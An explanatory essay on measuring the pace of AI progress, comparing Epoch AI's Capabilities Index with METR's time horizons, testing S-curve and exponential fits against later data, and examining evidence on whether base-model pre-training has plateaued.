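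As an invented example, suppose models P and Q score 27% and 73% on an easy benchmark, models Q and R score 12% and 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2. The logistic function gives 27% at −1 and 73% at +1. Dividing by the slope puts P 5 points below the easy benchmark's difficulty and Q 5 points above it. Likewise, Q is 10 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty and R is level with it. Q therefore leads P by 10 points and R leads Q by 10, so R is 20 points ahead of P, even though P and R took different benchmarks.

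The gaps between P, Q and R depend heavily on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.4, the same scores would put R only 5 points ahead of Q and 15 ahead of P.

The numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets freezing water at 0 and boiling water at 100, so the scores do not imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. But Epoch AI regards the units as equal, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

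METR's formula has the same form, with *log h* in place of *C* and *log t* in place of *D*. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, while Epoch AI infers it from AI models' scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that doing without an external measure of difficulty lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the resulting index harder to interpret.

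### The same progress on two scales

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. With that rule, anyone can convert one scale into the other:

*time horizon = starting horizon × 2^(ECI points gained / 5)*

The table applies it to an invented model series that starts at an ECI of 130 and a horizon of 20 minutes. Its ECI rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for reasoning models.

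| Year | ECI | Yearly gain | Time horizon | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | | 20 minutes | |
| 1 | 144 | 14 points | 2.3 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 158 | 14 points | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 | 172 | 14 points | 113 hours | 96 hours |

For the same models, the ECI column follows a straight line while the time-horizon column grows exponentially, doubling every 130 days. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since they cover different periods and Epoch AI's rule is approximate.

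The three models in the METR example show the same pattern. From each model to the next, the average score rises by 18.5 points and the horizon quadruples. Progress therefore looks linear on a plot of scores and exponential on a plot of horizons.

A change of pace shows up on both scales, even though progress can look linear on one and exponential on the other. If the yearly ECI gain rose from 14 points to 20, the doubling time of the horizon would shrink to three months. A changing doubling time is therefore more informative than the upward curve of the horizon chart for the dispute between the exponential and domain-by-domain accounts.

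The doubling time depends on what researchers choose to measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Success rates fall on longer tasks for both people and models, and the new horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross. A small rise in one curve can move that point a long way.

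### Whether capability has a true scale

Some critics argue that neither measure can reveal the shape of AI progress, because nobody knows how to put capability on a proper scale. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives the order but not the size of the gaps. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit means the same amount everywhere. Length and duration also have a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense, whereas 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A claim that capability grows linearly requires an interval scale, and a claim that it grows exponentially requires a true zero as well. The critics accept that test results can rank models, but doubt that the results can measure the gaps between them.

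The ECI's equal units come from its link function, the logistic curve that relates scores to capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit. Statisticians also use an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution for test results, and it would make those gains 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49. It is often impossible to tell from test scores alone which curve is right. Changing the link function would stretch some parts of the ECI and compress others, though the overall picture would probably stay much the same.

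A bigger worry is that researchers write new benchmarks when models have saturated the old ones, and aim them at whatever current models find difficult. This could matter a lot, because in the example with P, Q and R, a steeper slope cut R's lead from 20 points to 15 without changing any scores. Epoch AI can estimate slopes only by assuming that results on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, shifted or stretched. If they don't, a new generation of benchmarks could bend the ECI trend even if models kept improving at the old pace. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test the skills that reasoning training targeted, so some of the acceleration Epoch AI found in that period may come from the tests.

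The time horizon has a true zero and proper units, but those units measure human time. Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to fix problems in METR's own code and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The staff were probably not 5 to 18 times as capable. Working time seems to multiply when a task becomes somewhat harder or the worker is somewhat less familiar with it. If so, the time horizon of a model that improves by the same amount each year will grow exponentially.

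Treating hours as units of capability also has the strange consequence that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

A measure can be useful without being a true scale of capability. An hour of skilled work means something to an employer or a minister, which an ECI of 150 does not, and people can make dated forecasts in hours and check them. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In November,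 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the original median, although METR had by then moved to harder tasks.

This reply works for forecasts of the time horizon itself, which need only a stable relationship between horizons and dates. Predicting something else, such as how many jobs AI will change, also requires evidence on how that quantity depends on the horizon. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate.

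### Where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI

One part of the scale problem is open to testing. METR's formula treats equal ratios of human time as equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as hard for AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced *log t* in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of several joined pieces:

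*log-odds of success = a − β·f(log t)*

The number *a* is a model's ability. The spline *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and is the same for every model. The only restriction on the spline's shape is that difficulty cannot fall as tasks get longer.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In the flat section, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs only a modest improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes, but a far larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. METR puts the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at an hour, so a good part of that seventeenfold increase came where progress was easiest.

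Nguyen and Fithian also tried a version in which each task had its own difficulty, scattered around the spline. This allowed for a model's repeated attempts at a task tending to have the same result. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

The reanalysis tested the two versions by leaving out whole families of similar tasks, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the missing results. Both versions did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods give almost the same answer for the strongest models. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models more than those for 2026 models.

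It also suggests that METR's chart, though labelled as time horizons, may in effect plot general ability on its tasks, expressed in minutes. After a simple rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But the tasks stop at 30 hours, and nobody knows the shape of the spline beyond that. Another flat stretch would make horizons jump after a small gain in ability, while a steep one would make steady improvement look as if it had stalled.

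### How precise a single time horizon is

A single model's time horizon is a rough estimate, especially for the strongest models. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR also tried several reasonable changes to its analysis of that model.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Without publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |
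| With a correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| With both changes | 5.3 hours |

A handful of tasks account for the drop in the second row, most of them machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks, so the drop may just show how much a few tasks can affect the result.

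Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Because the times are noisy, the longest tasks are also likely to include some whose length was overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

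To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method gives only a rough answer. In some simulations the extra noise had no effect, while in others it more than doubled the horizon.

Proposed corrections to the 80% horizon go in opposite directions. METR's alternative curves raise it by up to 100%, whereas Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that it is about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

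The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Many errors shift all the horizons together in roughly this way. For instance, a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. The exponential trend also doesn't depend much on the choice of curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many shapes other than the logistic still produce an exponential trend.

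*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's standard method leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The confidence intervals also became 14% wider.

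These tests varied the human times but not the choice of tasks, which can change the growth rate further. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower estimates for older ones make the trend steeper.

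METR's doubling time could also be biased if its stronger testers tended to do the harder tasks, because the recorded human times for those tasks would be too short. The error would grow as models moved on to longer tasks, so the true horizon would be rising faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and has asked METR for the records needed to do so.

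## Exponential, S-curve or faster: what fits the time-horizon data

The growth rate is the most dependable number on METR's chart, but METR's estimate of it has changed a lot. Time horizons now appear to double about twice as fast as METR first estimated in March 2025.

### How the trend steepened

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. A quantity that doubles every *m* months multiplies by 2^(12/*m*) each year, so the horizons grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, they lay close to a straight line, and release date accounted for 98% of their variation.

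By that summer the pace already looked faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer history. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

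In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend on its larger collection of tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed from 196 days, partly because METR reused the oldest models' earlier results instead of running them on the new tasks.

METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but did worse on tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a description of the tasks as about a working week long, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working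 days.

| Estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models, harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Over two years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies the horizon by 11, while growth of 10 times a year multiplies it by 100. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that horizon around September 2027 at the November rate, and around June 2028 at the original rate.

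However, the doubling time has not clearly kept shrinking. For models released since 2024, METR's January estimate was 89 days on the new tasks and 109 days on the old ones. The November figure works out to about 110 days. This looks more like a single change of pace around 2024 than continuous acceleration.

The record horizons cannot settle whether growth slowed in 2026, because they come from different collections of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025, and a rise from there to 27 hours in about a year is a doubling every five months, which might suggest a slowdown if the two figures were comparable.

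### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, between those last two updates, Ge and colleagues argued that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art on its original tasks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. Their simplest fit was a single logistic curve:

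*h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)*

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how steeply the curve rises and when it reaches its inflection point. Ge and colleagues chose *γ* and these two parameters to minimise the squared differences between the curve and METR's horizons. The resulting inflection point was 6 June 2025, several months before the release of the newest model in the data. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but placed its inflection point far in the future.

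The single curve gives no reason why progress should level off, so Ge and colleagues also built the model with separate base and reasoning components:

*h = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)*

In the main version, *base* and *reasoning* are logistic functions of the release date that run from 0 to 1. For a model without reasoning training, or with reasoning switched off, *reasoning* is 0 and the bracket equals 1, so the horizon depends on the base model alone. For other models the bracket multiplies the base, so if *γ₂* were 9, fully developed reasoning would make the horizon ten times as long. Ge and colleagues chose multiplication because reasoning cannot work without a strong base model and greatly increases what a strong one can do. They acknowledge that this assumption needs much more validation.

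They fitted this model to the passes and failures on individual tasks. The fit put the base component's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component's at 6 June 2026. The first date is hard to reconcile with their account, in which base models had levelled off by about 2023. A logistic curve is only halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so in this fit the base component could still double after November 2024.

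The inflection date for reasoning is even less well supported. About seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, and the newest of them came out more than six months before the supposed inflection. The fit therefore placed the inflection in a period with no data.

Ge and colleagues compared the logistic version with two others, one in which both components grow exponentially and one in which both follow splines. The table gives each curve's mean squared error in predicting the horizons. Taking the square root of that gives a typical error in minutes.

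| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curves fit best, but Ge and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as fair. Their models have more parameters than METR's exponential, and they tested every curve on the same 15 AI models they had used to fit it. The single logistic curve was also the only one fitted to minimise the error reported in the table. METR's regression minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-component models maximise the probability of the observed passes and failures.

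They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They also write that it will be critical to check, as new data arrives, which models forecast progress more accurately.

### The ceilings these fits imply

That data is now available. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so if the inflection is in the past, the time horizon has less than one doubling left. Even at METR's original, slower rate, one doubling takes only seven months.

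Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but METR's horizons on the same tasks allow an estimate. The horizon was 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. A curve with its inflection on 6 June would have been near these values at that point, which puts its ceiling at about twice that, or 190 to 220 minutes (3.1 to 3.6 hours).

In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a record horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks. This alone was weak evidence against the implied ceiling, since the interval around the estimate ran from under 2 hours to 21. Claude Opus 4.6 provided stronger evidence, because even 5.3 hours, the low end of Cotra's interval around its 12-hour estimate, is above the ceiling.

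METR measured Opus 4.6 on its newer tasks, which had raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage, to make the comparison fairer, gives at most 5.6 hours. That is roughly the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than half the central estimate.

Errors in the human times could also have inflated the 12 hours. METR suggests that correcting for them might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, and cannot rule out a cut of 60%. That would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, so some combination of corrections could still reconcile its result with the single curve. The later results are very hard to reconcile with it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks, so the result supports little more than a lower bound of 16 hours. The 27 hours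 of November are seven to nine times the implied ceiling.

The model with separate base and reasoning components allows more growth, though its ceiling can be estimated only roughly. Ge and colleagues report that its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's original trend is at about 100 minutes in June 2025 and reaches 5.5 hours a year later. At that point the reasoning component is halfway to its ceiling and the base component has completed most of its growth, so the horizon could still grow by a little more than a factor of two. That would put the ceiling at around 12 or 13 hours.

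Opus 4.6 had reached that level by February 2026, four months before the reasoning component was predicted to reach half its maximum. By November the best models were at about twice the ceiling. The tasks had changed again by then, but that change would have to have doubled the measured time horizons to explain the gap. Both fits therefore look wrong about where progress would level off, though it may still level off at some higher point.

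### Why minutes and logarithms favour different curves

The single logistic curve failed within months even though its typical error was only five minutes. This is in large part because squared error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models. The example below uses invented numbers for two models and two candidate curves.

| | Measured | Curve P | Curve Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
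| Newer model | 200 minutes | 190 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Total squared error in minutes | | 109 | 2,500 |
| Total squared error in natural logarithms | | 1.92 | 0.08 |

Curve P is off by a factor of four for the older model, an error of only three minutes. Curve Q is 25% too low for the newer model, an error of 50 minutes. P fits 23 times better than Q when errors are measured in minutes, but 23 times worse when they are measured on a logarithmic scale.

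The same thing happens with the real data. A logistic curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 215 minutes can pass exactly through METR's value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and within a few minutes of its value for GPT-5. At March 2023, the same curve gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of about 12 seconds, but METR had measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is wrong there by a factor of 26, yet this adds only five minutes to its error. By contrast, a miss of about 208 minutes on one model would be enough to produce the error of the version with two exponential components, the worst in Ge and colleagues' table.

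Whether to fit time horizons in minutes or on a log scale depends on how the measurement errors grow with the horizon. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4's confidence interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and GPT-5's from 68 to 281 minutes. Both extend about a factor of two either side of the estimate, but in minutes GPT-5's interval is 27 times as wide. When errors are proportional like this, a fit on a log scale weights the models evenly, while minimizing squared error in minutes lets noise in the newest results distort the curve.

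A straight line on a logarithmic scale can fit six years of data very closely even if the trend changed in the last six months, because a few recent models have little influence on the overall fit. The close fit that Kwa and colleagues reported is therefore good evidence of exponential growth from 2019 to 2025, but much weaker evidence on whether a slowdown had just begun.

METR also objects more generally that when the data cover only the early, near-exponential part of a logistic curve, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". This may explain why Kwa and colleagues and Ge and colleagues disagree by years about the inflection point, even though they fitted the same kind of curve to overlapping data.

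### What a product of S-curves can do

The theorem that Ge and colleagues prove about multiplied logistic curves concerns the function

*f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)*

where *x* is time, *k* is the number of technologies and *α*, which must be at least 2, is the time between one inflection point and the next. Up to time zero, the function stays within a factor of five of pure exponential growth at rate *k*. After the last inflection, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is roughly

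*f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)*

Ge and colleagues describe this middle phase as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base. The logarithm of the middle expression is −(α/2)·(k − x/α)². Its slope, the growth rate, is *k − x/α*, which falls by one from each inflection point to the next. The exact values for three technologies with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12 are as follows.

| Time | Growth rate | Doubling time |
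|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

The doubling time gets longer at every step, and the same would happen with any fixed set of logistic curves multiplied in this way, whatever their number, spacing or steepness. A single logistic curve *σ(x)* grows at the rate 1 − *σ(x)*, which always falls over time. When curves multiply, their growth rates add, and a sum of falling rates also falls.

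The doubling time in METR's data fell from about seven months to less than four, so the function in the theorem cannot describe what happened between 2019 and 2026.

The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because its reasoning term is *1 + γ₂·reasoning*. While reasoning is near zero, the term stays near 1 and contributes no growth. Once reasoning improves, the term rises and adds its growth to that of the base model, so the doubling time can shrink for a while. The theorem omits the 1, which rules out the possibility that a new technique speeds up progress when it arrives.

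The S-curve hypothesis predicts a burst of faster growth after 2024 if reasoning training was a new and powerful technique. The burst alone can't show whether the faster rate will last, because under that hypothesis growth can stay rapid until the gains from reasoning training start to run out.

### Eight curves tested on later data

All the errors in Ge and colleagues' table measure how well a curve fits the data it was fitted to. In April 2026, Epoch AI used a more demanding test called expanding-window validation. It fitted eight curves to data from early models, checked their predictions for later ones, then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. The main score was the typical prediction error over the following six months.

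Epoch AI applied it to four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the ECI, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2. A straight line on the logarithm of the horizon means ordinary exponential growth in the horizon itself. The table translates each curve accordingly.

| Curve | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant doubling time |
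| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new doubling time when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one break | One doubling time, or a change at a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Doubling time shrinks very gradually |
| Quadratic | Growth rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Growth rate itself rises exponentially |
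| Hyperbolic | Horizon becomes infinite on a finite date |

On the three measures that had accelerated (the time horizon, the ECI and the mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For the time horizon, that would cut a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months, close to METR's later estimates. The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best.

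Epoch AI checked whether the result depended on how it had chosen the data. It tried including only record-setting models, including only the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and filling in daily values between releases so that a month with many releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held each time. It also left out single models, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether a different curve would do best. For any one measure, several accelerating curves predicted well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the precise growth rate.

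The best-fitting curve changes slope when reasoning models arrive and is a straight line again afterwards. For the time horizon, this means a shorter doubling time that then stays constant. METR's January and November estimates are consistent with this pattern, since their rates are roughly the same. The evidence favours a single step up to a faster exponential over a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

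Epoch AI's comparison has two limits. First, it separates reasoning models from other models in hindsight. Each curve was fitted without the later results used to validate it, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known that reasoning models were about to arrive or where to start a new line. Second, several other things changed in the same months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation while models answer, so the split does not show which of them mattered.

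The second limit is that none of the eight curves was an S-curve. Those with two lines or a break could have shown a slowdown, but none had a ceiling. The comparison is strong evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but it did not test whether logistic growth would have predicted later results even better.

### How high a ceiling the data can rule out

Whether time horizons have a ceiling depends partly on why long tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who show that small improvements in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in task length. If a task consists of many independent steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. With mistakes in 0.5% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing about 138, and with mistakes in 0.1%, about 693.

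In this simple calculation, the horizon doubles each time the error rate per step halves, even when accuracy is rising only from 99% towards 100% and looks saturated on a chart. The horizon levels off only if the error rate stops falling, for example because some steps require knowledge the model cannot get. Models that notice and fix their mistakes could have longer horizons than this calculation predicts.

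Cotra suggests that the horizon might instead rise sharply, because software projects that take months usually consist of smaller pieces, whereas debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project while others did the pieces, and together they might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months and people benefit from understanding the whole project. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and for those the time horizon would stop being a useful measure.

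In March 2026 Cotra guessed that by the end of the year agents would have horizons of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure them. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, well short of that guess, although it was measured on different tasks. Measurement was already a serious problem in March. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged collection of tasks as nearly saturated. For several months of 2026, METR's chart could hardly have shown whether progress in the best models was speeding up or slowing down.

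Evidence from everyday work might show a slower trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated to METR's scale from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday work could still be improving exponentially with a delay, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's November rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which is stronger evidence against them than the gap. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the difference lasted, the trend on METR's tasks would be a poor guide to ordinary work.

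If time horizons on METR's tasks were following a logistic curve with a ceiling roughly five times the current level, the slowdown so far would be hard to distinguish from noise. A logistic curve that has reached a fifth of its ceiling grows 20% more slowly than it did at the start, so its doubling time is 25% longer. METR's January estimate of the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and the upper end is 23% above the estimate. The slowdown would be especially hard to detect if it affected only the latest few models.

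With the best horizon at 27 hours, the data therefore cannot rule out a ceiling of about 135 hours, or just over three working weeks. A logistic curve with that ceiling and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months would pass its inflection point around the middle of 2027. The data do rule out the ceiling of a few hours implied by the single logistic curve of February 2026.

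## Whether the base models have stopped improving

The S-curve fits to METR's data depend on the claim that base models have levelled off, which Ge and colleagues think happened around 2023 because further scaling cost too much. The comparison with ResNet depends on a similar claim. For years, outsiders could test such claims only indirectly, by comparing finished products. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later.

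### Two meanings of a plateau

People who say that pre-training has plateaued may mean that it no longer works, so that a larger or better-designed training run doesn't produce a better base model. They may also mean that it still works but costs too much. Researchers usually describe the effect of computing power on loss with a formula like this one:

*loss = E + A·C^(−α)*

*C* is the computing power used for training, and *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to earlier runs. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above *E*. The table uses invented numbers, with *E* at 0.4 and *α* at 0.1.

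| Training cost | Loss | Improvement | Extra cost per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.000 | | |
| $100 million | 0.877 | 0.123 | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 0.779 | 0.098 | $92 million |
| $10 billion | 0.701 | 0.078 | $1.2 billion |

Pre-training keeps working throughout this example, but a company that could get a similar improvement elsewhere for $500 million would not pay for the last row. This kind of economic plateau can end, for instance when chips get cheaper, researchers find methods that lower the loss at the same cost, or the cheaper alternatives run out.

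### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Press reports of weak returns from larger training runs began in late 2024, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them in February 2025. OpenAI had pre-trained it with about ten times the computing power of GPT-4. The technical notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster of machines could supply that much, so the company had to spread the run over several. The notes list the model's price as $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, which were 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices.

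Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that each main GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 operations to pre-train GPT-5. OpenAI instead used less computing power for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which seemed to support headlines that scaling was dead.

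However, GPT-4.5 was about as good as its size predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate the expected gain. Meta released them within eight months, and training methods probably changed little in that time, so the models differ mostly because of computing power. Extrapolating the trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute gives a score at or slightly below GPT-4.5's. Researchers had simply found that other parts of training could improve performance much more cheaply.

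Epoch AI similarly attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training. The comparison covers only the final run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the total cost of developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

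This history fits the economic kind of plateau. It gives little support to the idea that pre-training had stopped working.

### OpenAI's pre-training loss

OpenAI published data on 13 base models, all tested on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

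| Model or level | Pre-training loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to the middle of OpenAI's target range would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

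Most of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz, in the post on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, despite coming almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception. It scored similarly to GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so OpenAI already had a base model of that quality in early 2025, though few customers would pay its price. The clear improvement began with GPT-5.3.

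Ge and colleagues were therefore roughly right about the levelling-off between 2023 and 2025, at least at OpenAI, and about its cause. But their model requires the base component to keep approaching a ceiling, and in 2026 OpenAI's base models improved faster than at any time since GPT-4.

How much faster is open to dispute, because the loss figures have several weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a word into two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The average loss per token is 0.40. If a new tokenizer treats the word as one token, an equally good model gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the loss rises to 0.80. A switch to larger tokens could therefore have hidden some progress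 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

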